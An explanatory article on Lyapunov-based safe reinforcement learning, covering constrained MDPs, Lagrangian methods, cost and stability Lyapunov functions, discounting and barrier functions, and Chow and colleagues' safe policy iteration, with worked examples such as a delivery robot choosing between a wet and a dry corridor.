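# Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning and its approximate Lyapunov functions

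## Background: costs, budgets and functions that fall along a trajectory

Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a decision-making program under a safety requirement that should hold both during and after learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, observes the results, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward or incur less cost. A robot that learns this way on its own hardware can wreck it. To address this risk, the methods use Lyapunov functions, which Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the late 19th century to study whether moving systems settle down. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system. If that number never rises from one step to the next, it will never exceed its starting value, so checking single steps is enough to establish a limit that holds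 for the whole future.

### States, actions and values

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in a state x, and the agent chooses an action a and incurs an immediate cost c(x,a). The environment then moves to a next state x′ with transition probability P(x′|x,a), which depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each state. Many texts maximise rewards instead of minimising costs; a cost is a negative reward.

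For example, a delivery robot is on its way to a charging dock, and the cost is the time it takes. It starts in a hall, where its two actions are to head for a short corridor with a wet floor or a long dry one. Leaving the hall takes one minute, and crossing the dry corridor takes four. Each attempt to cross the wet corridor takes one minute and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot slips and tries again.

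The value function V(x) is the expected total cost from state x under a given policy. In the wet corridor, each step takes one minute and leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.2, so V = 1 + 0.2V, which gives 1.25 minutes. The Q-function Q(x,a) is the expected total cost if the agent takes action a in state x and follows the policy afterwards. In the hall, Q is 2.25 minutes for the wet route and 5 minutes for the dry one. If the policy chooses each route with probability 0.5, V in the hall is 3.625 minutes.

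The equation for the wet corridor is an instance of a general rule. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the Bellman operator for a policy π and any cost h as

T[V](x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · [ h(x,a) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′) ].

The Bellman operator takes a guess V about future costs and returns a new guess, which is the cost of one step plus the expected old guess at the next state. The true value function is the guess that the operator leaves unchanged, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it. In the wet corridor, a first guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.2, then 1.24, and approaches 1.25. A first guess of 2 becomes 1.4, then 1.28, then 1.256, and approaches the same number from above.

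Tasks without an end need a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ to the power t and so keeps the total finite. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. Discounting also makes the Bellman operator a contraction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) gives this property for Q-functions. Each application of the operator multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated applications converge from any starting estimate. Chow and colleagues avoid discounting by assuming that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

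### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second cost. In Chow and colleagues' version, the agent incurs a constraint cost d(x) in each state x, and the expected sum of these costs from the start state x0 to the end of the episode, D(x0), must not exceed a budget d0. The task is to find the policy with the lowest ordinary cost among those with D(x0) ≤ d0. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use the same definition with rewards and a discount in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. They see an advantage in keeping reward and constraint cost separate, because an agent then cannot make up for harmful behaviour with a high reward.

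Suppose each minute on the wet floor carries a constraint cost of 1 and the budget is 0.5. A robot that takes the wet route with probability p has an expected constraint cost of 1.25p, so p can be at most 0.4. The best policy within the budget uses all of it by taking the wet route on 40% of trips. It averages 3.9 minutes per trip, compared with 2.25 for a robot with no limit on constraint cost and 5 for one that always stays dry.

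The example also shows that the constraint is mild. In 40% of trips the robot spends at least a minute on the wet floor, twice the budget, yet the policy is still safe by the CMDP's definition. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that a limit on expected cumulative cost is weaker than a rule that must hold at every time step, and that many CMDP algorithms guarantee nothing about any single trajectory.

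### Safe at convergence and safe during training

Linear programming solves a CMDP when the model is known and the number of states is finite. The Lagrangian method is the common tool for unknown or very large environments. The agent minimises its ordinary cost plus a multiplier λ times the amount by which D(x0) exceeds d0. Training raises λ while D(x0) is above d0 and lowers it while D(x0) is below d0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

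The robot's wet route costs 2.25 + 1.25λ and its dry route costs 5, so they are equal at λ = 2.2. Suppose λ starts at zero, the robot adopts the lowest-cost policy after every update, and each update adds a tenth of the overspend to λ (or subtracts a tenth of the underspend). The first thirty policies all take the wet corridor, with an expected constraint cost of 1.25. After that, λ hovers around 2.2 and the policy switches between always wet and always dry, going over budget in two rounds out of five. Over many rounds the constraint cost averages exactly 0.5, but none of the individual policies solves the constrained problem. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, so their swings are milder, but the cause is the same.

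*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traced the oscillations to the update rule. The multiplier λ adds up past violations, which is a form of integral control and tends to overshoot when badly tuned. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on changing λ more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues added terms that react to the current violation and its rate of change, which markedly reduced the oscillations in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with hazards. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a cycle in which the multiplier responds late, causing first violations and then excessive caution.

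Safety at convergence means that the policy at the end of training respects the budget, and safety during training means that every policy the agent runs before then does too. The stricter requirement matters only where training itself can do damage. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that an agent with a faithful simulator or a massive dataset can make its mistakes offline, but that robots and autonomous vehicles rarely have a perfect simulator. They add that safe exploration is almost impossible with no prior knowledge, because an agent without a model discovers dangerous transitions only by making them. The agent must therefore be given some prior knowledge, either a rough model or a baseline policy already known to respect the budget.

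The Lagrangian method is simple, which matters a good deal in practice. Stooke and colleagues judged that the early Lyapunov methods for CMDPs gave mixed performance gains over it, were nontrivial to implement and came with no clear guidance for tuning. The Lyapunov approach is therefore attractive mainly for its guarantee on the intermediate policies produced during training.

### What the energy of a pendulum proves

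The textbook illustration of a Lyapunov function is a pendulum with friction. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, starts from its equation of motion, ml²θ̈ + mgl sin θ = −bθ̇, where θ is the angle from the hanging position, θ̇ the angular velocity, θ̈ the angular acceleration, m the mass, l the length, g gravity and b the friction. There is no convenient formula for θ as a function of time, so one cannot simply compute where the pendulum will be in an hour. Its energy is easy to write down. Measured from the hanging position at rest, it is

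v = ½ml²θ̇² + ml·g(1 − cos θ).

Differentiating the energy v and substituting the equation of motion gives a rate of change of −bθ̇². This rate is never positive, so the energy never rises along any trajectory.

Two conclusions follow without solving for the motion. First, the pendulum can never reach a state with more energy than it has now, so if it is released with less than 2mgl, the energy of standing upright at rest, it will never swing over the top. Second, it must eventually come to rest. This conclusion needs an extra step, because the energy momentarily stops falling at each turning point, where the velocity is zero. Tedrake supplies that step with a theorem of LaSalle. Gravity sets the pendulum moving again after each turning point, so its energy can stay constant only at an equilibrium.

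The same argument takes a simpler form for an agent that acts in discrete steps. Suppose v(x′) ≤ v(x) for every state x in some region {v ≤ c} and every possible next state x′. A system that starts in the region is still there after one step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step, so it never leaves. This replaces a check at every future time with a check at every state in the region, but a pendulum or a robot arm has infinitely many states.

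The same reasoning applies to budgets. In the wet corridor, where time and constraint cost coincide, the guess of 2 passed a one-step test because it was at least the present cost plus the expected guess at the next step, 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. Further applications of the Bellman operator only lower the figure, so 2 is an upper bound on the true cost, and we can establish this without calculating the true value of 1.25. Tedrake describes a similar simplification in optimal control, where a value function has to decrease at exactly the rate at which the system incurs cost, while a Lyapunov function only has to decrease.

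### Controllers that were safe by design

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. They restricted the agent's choices so that every available action was safe, rather than checking what the agent had learned. Their main theorem uses a target region and a function L that is positive everywhere outside it. Suppose that, in every state outside the region, every available action leads either into the region or to a state where L is lower by at least a fixed amount Δ. Then, from a starting state x, the system enters the region within L(x)/Δ steps, rounded up. If it were still outside after that many steps, L would have fallen to zero or below, which contradicts its being positive there. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the available actions, so the result covers an untrained agent that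 acts at random.

Perkins and Barto first tested their method on swinging a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent has to rock the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The motor changes the energy at a rate equal to its torque times the angular velocity, so pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. Perkins and Barto built two controllers on this principle, one at full strength and one at half, with a correction near the angles where torque and gravity would cancel out. They defined the Lyapunov function L as the energy the pendulum still lacked. The agent learned only when to switch between the two controllers. In three further experiments they loosened the design, and they ran 25 independent repetitions of each.

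| What the agent could choose | First ten test trials that reached the goal | Mean time to goal, last 1,000 test trials | Longest test trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Those two, plus constant torque left or right | 96.0% | 19.8 s | hit the 900-step limit |
| Constant torque left or right | 82.4% | 19.5 s | hit the 900-step limit |
| Constant torque, plus a standard balancing controller, with no energy-based goal | 50.4% | 18.7 s | hit the 900-step limit |

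The agent in the second row had both safe controllers available and still failed some test trials, because it was free to ignore them. The guarantee came from forcing L to fall at every step, not merely from offering actions that could lower it. However, late in training, the agent restricted to the two energy-raising controllers had the longest mean time to goal of the four. Near a turning point, the fastest policy pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum round sooner, which briefly lowers the energy, and the restricted agent could not do that. A simulated three-joint arm showed the same trade-off on a larger scale. The worst single test trial had a cost of 2,412 with the restriction and 244,510 without it, but late in training the unrestricted agent had the lower cost per trial, at 284 against 320.

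Perkins and Barto acknowledged that the method requires someone to know a suitable Lyapunov function and, in their examples, the equations of motion. If an agent's designers know the equations, it can learn in simulation, where, as they concede, safety during learning is not an issue.

### From known functions to estimated ones

Later researchers tried to keep the guarantee with less knowledge, using estimates where Perkins and Barto had a formula. Chow and colleagues objected that earlier Lyapunov functions were hand-crafted, with no principle for designing them, and computed theirs from the constraint costs of a baseline policy. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) kept a given Lyapunov function but learned the dynamics from data, with error bars. Others trained a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function.

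An example from Tedrake's notes shows how uncertainty about a system can shrink the region where a Lyapunov proof holds. In the example, a single number x changes at the rate −x + αx³. If α is exactly 1, the function ½x² falls towards zero from every starting point between −1 and 1. If α is known only to lie between 3/4 and 3/2, the function is certain to fall only for x within about 0.82 of zero. The proof still holds on this smaller region because the uncertainty in α has a known limit. If α were fitted to data with no limit on the error, the same calculation would still give an interval, but it would not prove anything about the real system.

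Much current work falls between those two cases. Wendl and colleagues observe that methods with safety proofs often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to ensure safety during learning. A Lyapunov certificate is a function together with a check that it meets the conditions of the proof. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether these certificates remain valid under function approximation, when a trained function replaces the exact one. Methods differ in which exact quantity their proof needs, and in how much of the guarantee remains when that quantity comes from a neural network, a bound on how fast a function can change, or a finite number of samples.

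## Two kinds of Lyapunov function: bounded cost and stability

In safe reinforcement learning, "Lyapunov function" can mean two different things. A cost Lyapunov function sets an upper limit on the harm a policy will accumulate, as the guess of 2 minutes did for the wet corridor. A stability Lyapunov function decreases at every step until the system settles at a target, much as the pendulum's energy does. Chow and colleagues use the cost version. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses the stability version.

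| | Cost Lyapunov function L | Stability Lyapunov function v |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Random transitions, start state x0 | Deterministic transitions, target state 0 |
| Fixed values | L ≥ 0 everywhere, L = 0 at the end of the episode, L(x0) ≤ d0 | v(0) = 0, v > 0 elsewhere |
| One-step condition | L(x) ≥ d(x) + expected L at the next state | v(f(x)) < v(x) for every x ≠ 0 with v(x) ≤ c |
| Conclusion | Expected total constraint cost from x0 is at most d0 | Every trajectory that starts with v ≤ c stays there and converges to 0 |

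Here f(x) is the next state when the agent follows its policy in state x. The states with v(x) ≤ c form a level set of v.

### From one step to a whole budget

At the start state, the one-step condition for L is L(x0) ≥ d(x0) + E[L(x1)], where E stands for the expected value. The same condition holds at x1, wherever the first step leads, so d(x1) + E[L(x2)] can take the place of L(x1). After k steps of this substitution,

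L(x0) ≥ E[d(x0) + d(x1) + … + d(xₖ₋₁)] + E[L(xₖ)].

L is never negative, so the inequality remains true without the last term. Every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. If k is that number, the remaining sum is the full expected constraint cost D(x0), so D(x0) ≤ L(x0) ≤ d0.

The proof requires the one-step condition to hold in every state the policy can reach, but it does not depend on how L was obtained. Chow and colleagues therefore compute L from a baseline policy and accept any new policy that satisfies the same inequality, called the Lyapunov constraint, with that L.

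For the delivery robot, suppose L is 0.5 in the hall, 1.25 in the wet corridor and 0 in the dry one. The hall has no constraint cost, so the condition there is 0.5 ≥ 1.25p, and the robot may take the wet route on up to 40% of trips, as before. If L is 2 in the wet corridor, the limit falls to 25% and the average trip takes 4.31 minutes instead of 3.9. Too high a value there slows the robot but keeps it within the budget. A value of 1 is too low and fails the one-step test in the corridor, because 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, which is more than 1. If that value were used anyway, the robot would take the wet route on half its trips and its average constraint cost would be 0.625, above the budget of 0.5.

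### From one step to convergence

As with the pendulum's energy, v never rises, so a system that starts in the level set never leaves it. This alone doesn't prove convergence, because v could keep falling without approaching zero, like the sequence 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on, which stays above 1. Berkenkamp and colleagues rule this out by requiring the dynamics and v to be continuous. Suppose the values of v along a trajectory levelled off at some b > 0. The trajectory would then stay among the states where v lies between b and c. If these states form a closed and bounded set, the one-step drop v(x) − v(f(x)) has a smallest value m on it, and m is positive. After more than c/m steps, v would be negative, which is impossible. So v tends to zero, and the state tends to the target, the only place where v is zero. Perkins and Barto used the same counting argument but had to assume a minimum drop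 Δ, which here follows from continuity.

### What each guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the average cost over trips from one start state, so L can rise on individual trips. L rises from 0.5 to 1.25 when the robot enters the wet corridor and falls to zero when it takes the dry one, which keeps the average at 0.5. The guarantee would also allow a policy that spent 500 minutes on the wet floor in one trip out of a thousand and none in the rest.

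The budget limits how often bad trips can occur. Constraint costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that a trip's constraint cost is at least k times the budget is at most 1/k. For the robot, the chance of spending five minutes or more on the wet floor is at most 10%. The true figure is about one trip in 1,600, but the average alone is not enough to prove a bound that tight.

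A stability Lyapunov function gives a guarantee for every trajectory that starts in the level set, not just for the average one, but it doesn't rule out unsafe states inside that set. Berkenkamp and colleagues define failure as leaving the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system stays in the set and converges to the target. If a robot arm's level set includes a pose in which the arm hits a table, v can keep falling as the arm passes through that pose. Choosing a smaller c can exclude the pose, but this helps only if the arm can still start inside the smaller set.

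The decrease condition also does not limit the total cost. The function v = x² proves convergence both for a system that halves x at every step and for one that multiplies it by 0.999. If the cost of a step is x² and both systems start at x = 1, their total costs are 1.33 and about 500. Conversely, a robot that never leaves the dry hall satisfies every one-step budget condition with L = 0 but never reaches its dock.

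### Bounding the chance of reaching a hazard

Many safety requirements limit the probability that something harmful ever happens. Chow and colleagues show how to turn such a limit into a CMDP constraint. Suppose the probability of ever visiting a hazardous set of states must be at most d0. If each step in the set has a constraint cost of 1, the total also counts repeat visits, so its expected value is at least the probability of visiting the set. Keeping the expected total at or below d0 is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary.

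For an exact match, Chow and colleagues add a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1, meaning "still safe", and drops permanently to 0 on the step after the first hazardous state. The agent incurs a cost of 1 only when it is in a hazardous state with the flag still at 1. A trajectory that visits the hazard therefore has a total cost of 1 and any other has a total cost of 0, so the expected cost equals the probability of a visit. The appendix also prints a formula in which the flag drops on arrival at the hazard, but under that formula an agent that starts outside the hazard would never incur the cost.

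If entering the wet corridor is the hazard and the limit is 0.5, the robot can take the wet route on 50% of its trips instead of 40%, because further slips no longer count. A cost Lyapunov function for this problem has the value 0.5 in the hall, 1 in the wet corridor while the flag is up, and 0 there once the flag is down. More generally, its value in each state is an upper bound on the probability that a first visit is still to come.

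This version limits the fraction of bad runs, which an ordinary budget limits only loosely. But this version ignores all harm after the first visit, so a robot already on the wet floor has no safety reason to leave it quickly. A designer who cares about repeated harm needs a second budget to limit it.

### Value functions as stability Lyapunov functions

It is often hard to find a suitable v. Reinforcement learning already produces a value function for each policy, and Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that this function will do, provided that costs are strictly positive away from the target. Let ℓ(x) be the ordinary cost of the action the policy takes in state x. Without discounting, V(x) = ℓ(x) + V(f(x)), so V(f(x)) = V(x) − ℓ(x), which is less than V(x). (The inequality printed in the paper points the wrong way, but the argument is sound.)

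The equation for V is the cost condition with equality, so in a deterministic system, a cost Lyapunov function also satisfies the decrease condition wherever the constraint cost is positive.

The argument depends on V being finite. An infinite sum of positive costs can be finite only if the costs shrink towards zero, so a finite undiscounted value is already strong evidence that the system settles. A finite discounted value is not, because discounting can keep the total finite even when the costs grow.

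Consider a system in which x grows by 5% at every step, so that x⁺ = 1.05x, with cost x² and discount factor γ = 0.9. Each discounted cost is 0.9 × 1.05² = 0.99225 times the one before, so

V(x) = x² / (1 − 0.99225) ≈ 129x².

This function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, as a stability Lyapunov function should be, but it rises by about 10% at every step. Starting from x = 1, V grows from 129 to about 17,000 in fifty steps. With a discount factor of 0.91, the sum would be infinite and the instability would be obvious.

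The discounted equation V(x) = ℓ(x) + γV(f(x)) shows exactly when this happens. Rearranging it gives

V(f(x)) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x)] / γ,

so V falls only where the present cost ℓ(x) exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). In the example, (1 − γ)V(x) is 12.9x² and the cost is only x².

Berkenkamp and colleagues' argument uses no discount, but the practical version of their algorithm uses a discounted value function as v. This does not undermine their safety claim, because the algorithm then checks the decrease condition with a learned Gaussian-process model of the dynamics and accepts only a level set that passes. A poor candidate for v therefore leads to a small certified region, or none, rather than a false certificate.

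### Discount factors close to one

Suppose the expected future cost is never more than K times the present cost, so V(x) ≤ Kℓ(x) in every state. Then V falls at every step if γ is greater than 1 − 1/K. With the common choice γ = 0.99, K must be below 100. The growing system has K = 129 and would need γ above 0.992, but its γ is 0.9. The rule also excludes tasks in which most states have zero cost, because no finite K satisfies the bound in a state with zero present cost and some cost still to come.

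Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, study controllers that minimise a discounted cost. They assume that the system is controllable in a suitable sense and that its state is detectable from the cost, so that the cost cannot stay low while the state stays far from the target. Under these assumptions, the system approaches a neighbourhood of the target from any chosen bounded set of starting states. Moving the discount factor γ closer to 1 allows a smaller neighbourhood or a larger starting set. Convergence to the target itself requires stronger assumptions, and Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016) give separate sufficient conditions for it in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*.

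The conclusion is weaker still for systems with random disturbances. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to a region but may leave it between visits.

These results concern optimal controllers, and even an optimal controller can be unstable if its objective discounts future costs too heavily. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) revisits an example from Postoyan and colleagues in which the state follows x⁺ = 2x + u and each step costs x² + u². Without the control u, the state doubles at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the optimal controller shrinks x to 42% of its size at each step. With γ = 0.3, x grows by 8% per step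 under the optimal controller, because control adds to the cost now and most of the later growth is discounted away. The optimal controller stabilizes the system only if γ is greater than 1/3.

The available proofs require a γ much larger than 1/3. A theorem of Postoyan and colleagues adds a quadratic term to the discounted value function and guarantees stability for γ above 0.8090. The 1 − 1/K rule gives a threshold of 0.764, since the optimal undiscounted cost is about 4.24x². The proofs are conservative, because the discounted value function itself satisfies the decrease condition for every γ above 1/3. In one dimension, any positive multiple of x² falls whenever x shrinks.

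### Allowing temporary increases

Long and colleagues relax the decrease condition. Their generalized Lyapunov function V may rise at some steps, as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is below the present value:

(1/M) · [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x).

Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. If all of the next M values were at least V(x), their weighted average would be too, so at least one must be lower. Repeating the argument from a state with a lower value gives a sequence of states whose values tend to zero. Consecutive states in this sequence are at most M steps apart, so continuity extends this convergence to the states in between.

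With constant weights that average exactly 1, this condition implies an ordinary Lyapunov condition. For M = 2, define W(x) = V(x) + ½σ₂V(x₁). The change in W over one step equals the left side of the two-step condition minus V(x), so W falls at every step. The multi-step condition therefore proves stability only for systems that already have an ordinary Lyapunov function, but the function it uses can be simpler. Long and colleagues propose a different W, with geometrically shrinking weights, which can rise even when the multi-step condition holds. For example, with σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, successive V values of 1, 1.9 and 0.05 satisfy the two-step condition, but V(x) + 0.4V(x₁), which their formula allows, rises from 1.76 to 1.92.

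In the linear example, a two-step condition lowers the guaranteed threshold from 0.8090 to 0.6229, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. For trained policies, Long and colleagues add a neural network's output to the learned value function, and a second network outputs the weights. Training penalises violations of the multi-step condition.

They tested the method on two standard tasks that start with a hanging pole. One is a pendulum whose motor has a fifth of the torque needed to lift it directly, and the other is a pole on a moving cart. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states with M = 15 and at all 1,000,000 sampled cart-pole states with M = 20. Both tests left out a small ball around the target, because trained policies often settle near it rather than on it. These results are strong evidence but not proofs. Even if the samples are independent, 10,000 successes show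 only with 95% confidence that the condition fails at less than about 0.03% of the states in the sampled region.

Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs in a separate experiment, in which they trained small controllers and Lyapunov functions together. They used a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on neural-network outputs, to check the condition over a whole region. Increasing M from 1 to 3 roughly doubled the certified volume for a pendulum, from 42.87 to 89.59. The gain was about 10% for a vehicle following a circular path and for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Verification took longer with more steps. This pendulum was also a much easier case, because its motor could supply about eight times the torque needed to lift it.

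The relaxation weakens the safety guarantee. A trajectory that starts in the certified level set will converge to the target, but it may leave the set for a few steps on the way. The verifier checks only that these excursions stay within the larger region, so a designer can no longer rely on the level set to keep the system away from a hazard.

### Discounted values and hazards

According to Kushwaha and Biron, control theory usually uses Lyapunov functions to establish stability and barrier functions to keep a system out of unsafe states. A barrier function is negative in every unsafe state, and wherever it is non-negative, some action keeps it non-negative. The agent can therefore stay safe indefinitely without settling at a target.

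A discounted value function can be turned into a barrier function. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the agent a reward of 1 for every safe step and end the episode when it enters an unsafe state. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever has an optimal value of 100. If every other state leads to a violation within ten steps, the values of those states are at most about 9.6. Subtracting a threshold between 9.6 and 100 from the value function gives a barrier function. Because the gap is about 90, a learned value function still works with a suitable threshold if its error is at most 45 in every state.

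Tan and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole. With a standard network, the learned policy averaged 493 out of 500, but the barrier conditions held in only 48% of the sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the range of possible values raised this to 75%. The policy could score well because it rarely visited the states where the learned function was wrong.

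## Building a safe policy update from a known safe policy

Chow and colleagues build their Lyapunov function from a baseline policy. In the basic version of their method, the environment has finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, so a program can calculate every expected cost exactly. One possible baseline is the policy with the lowest constraint cost. If that policy exceeds the budget, no policy can meet it.

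In a small example, an agent starts in state x0 and has two actions. Action a leads to a harmless state s, and action b leads to a hazard h with a constraint cost of 1. The episode then ends. Action b has the lower ordinary cost, the constraint budget is 0.5, and the baseline policy always takes a. An agent that takes b with probability p has an expected constraint cost of p, so the best policy within the budget takes b half the time. As *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes, optimal policies for CMDPs are in general random, unlike those for ordinary MDPs.

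### The baseline's own cost

Let D_B(x) be the constraint cost that the baseline is expected to accumulate from state x onwards. It satisfies

D_B(x) = d(x) + Σₐ π_B(a|x) · Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · D_B(x′),

which is the one-step condition for a cost Lyapunov function, with equality. D_B is also non-negative, zero at the end of the episode and at most d0 at the start, so it is already a valid L.

However, the choice L = D_B is too strict to be much use on its own, because the Lyapunov constraint then forbids any change of action that would raise the expected future constraint cost in any state. In the example, D_B is 0 in x0 and s and 1 in h, so the constraint in x0 is p ≤ 0. The agent must keep taking a, even though none of the budget has been used.

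### Sharing out the unused budget

To allow the policy to differ from the baseline, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 to the constraint cost d(x) in each state. Their Lyapunov function L(x) is the baseline policy's expected total of d + ε from state x onwards. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes it similarly, as the baseline's cost value with an additional cost at each step.

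The auxiliary cost is only a bookkeeping device, and no agent ever incurs it. By construction, L(x) equals d(x) + ε(x) plus the baseline's expected L at the next state. The baseline therefore meets the one-step condition in state x with ε(x) to spare, and a new policy π meets it if

Σₐ [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] · Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) ≤ ε(x).

Under this inequality, changing the policy in state x may raise the expected next value of L by at most ε(x). *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) later used the same inequality but replaced the sum over actions with an integral.

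The start state limits how much auxiliary cost there can be in total. If N(x) is the expected number of visits the baseline makes to state x in an episode, then L(x0) = D_B(x0) + Σₓ N(x)ε(x). Keeping L(x0) within the budget therefore requires

Σₓ N(x) · ε(x) ≤ d0 − D_B(x0),

where the right-hand side is the unused budget.

In the example, the unused budget is 0.5 and the baseline visits x0 and s once each. An auxiliary cost of 0.25 in every state uses it up exactly. The resulting values are L(x0) = 0.5, L(s) = 0.25 and L(h) = 1.25. The Lyapunov constraint in x0 is now

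0.25(1 − p) + 1.25p ≤ 0.5,

so the agent may take b with a probability of up to 0.25.

### Which states should get it

Chow and colleagues reason that a larger auxiliary cost ε allows more policies and so is more likely to allow the best one. They therefore choose ε with a linear program that maximises the sum of ε(x) over all states, subject to the limit on Σ N(x)ε(x).

One unit of ε in state x uses N(x) units of budget, so the solution puts all of ε on the state that the baseline visits least often, where ε equals the unused budget divided by N(x). If the baseline never visits some state, N(x) is zero there and the sum has no finite maximum, so the program does not always have a solution. The paper argues that it does because ε = 0 satisfies the constraint, but this shows only that the constraint can be met.

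The hazard h is an unvisited state of this kind. Any auxiliary cost in h leaves L(x0) unchanged but raises L(h), which makes b harder to choose. If none of the 0.5 is used in other states and ε(h) is positive, the agent is not allowed to take b at all. A larger auxiliary cost can therefore allow fewer policies.

The same difficulty arises among visited states. If the whole 0.5 goes to x0, then L is 0.5 in x0, 0 in s and 1 in h, and after a single update the agent may take b with probability 0.5, which is the optimum. If it all goes to s instead, then L is 0.5 in both x0 and s, action a alone uses up the allowance, and p must stay at 0. Both choices have the same total, so the linear program does not distinguish between them. Budget is useful in states where the agent has a decision to make, but assigning it to a later state raises L there, so entering that state uses up more of the allowance.

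A simpler option is to give every state the same auxiliary cost,

ε = (d0 − D_B(x0)) / E[T],

where E[T] is the expected number of steps the baseline takes to finish. This is always finite, and it gives the 0.25 in the example. If E[T] is expensive to compute, Chow and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the length of an episode instead. The resulting ε is smaller and the update more cautious, but it is still safe. The constant version is also the one they use when neural networks estimate the costs.

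### Safe policy iteration

Each round of safe policy iteration starts from the current policy, which serves as the baseline for the next one.

1. Calculate the current policy's constraint cost D from every state, choose ε from the unused budget, and calculate L.
2. Calculate the current policy's ordinary cost V from every state.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities that minimise the immediate ordinary cost plus the expected V at the next state, subject to the Lyapunov constraint.

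Step 3 solves a small linear program for each state, whose variables are the probabilities of each action. Besides requiring the probabilities to be non-negative and sum to 1, the program has only one inequality, so there is always an optimal solution that gives positive probability to at most two actions.

With a constant auxiliary cost, the example goes as follows.

| Round | Current probability of b | Unused budget | ε | L(s) | L(h) | New probability of b |
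|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1.0625 | 0.4375 |

Each round closes half of the remaining gap to 0.5 and never overshoots. It closes only half because the agent has a choice in just one of the episode's two steps, so the share of the budget assigned to the second step has no effect. In a 200-step episode with a choice at only one step, each round would close 1/200 of the remaining gap, and closing half of the original gap would take 139 rounds.

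The ordinary cost never rises from one round to the next, in any state. The current policy meets the Lyapunov constraint, so it is one of the candidates in step 3, and the minimum over all candidates can't be worse. Following the new policy for one step and the current policy afterwards therefore costs at most V, the current policy's ordinary cost. Applying this inequality repeatedly, as in the argument for constraint costs, shows that the new policy's full ordinary cost is also at most V.

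### A feasible policy has a feasible successor

The central safety result, which Chow and colleagues call consistent feasibility, is that if the current policy stays within the budget, the next one does too. The proof has five steps, and each of the first four uses a quantity that is exact because the model is known.

| Step | Exact quantity it uses |
|---|---|
| The unused budget is not negative, so a suitable ε ≥ 0 exists | The current policy's expected constraint cost, D(x0) |
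| L(x0) is at most d0 | The expected number of visits to each state, or the expected episode length if ε is constant |
| The current policy meets the Lyapunov constraint in every state, so step 3 of the algorithm always has a solution | L in every state, and the transition probabilities under the current policy |
| The new policy meets the Lyapunov constraint in every state | The transition probabilities of every action the new policy may take, and L at each possible next state |
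| The new policy's expected constraint cost is at most L(x0), and so at most d0 | None beyond those above, since this is the substitution argument for cost Lyapunov functions |

The budget proof does not depend on how L was obtained, so a program with a known model can catch mistakes in computing L. If it computed L(h) as 0.6 instead of 1.25, the test in h would be 1 ≤ 0.6, and no policy could pass it. The program could then discard the update and keep the current policy, which is already safe. It still needs the transition probabilities, because the test depends on them.

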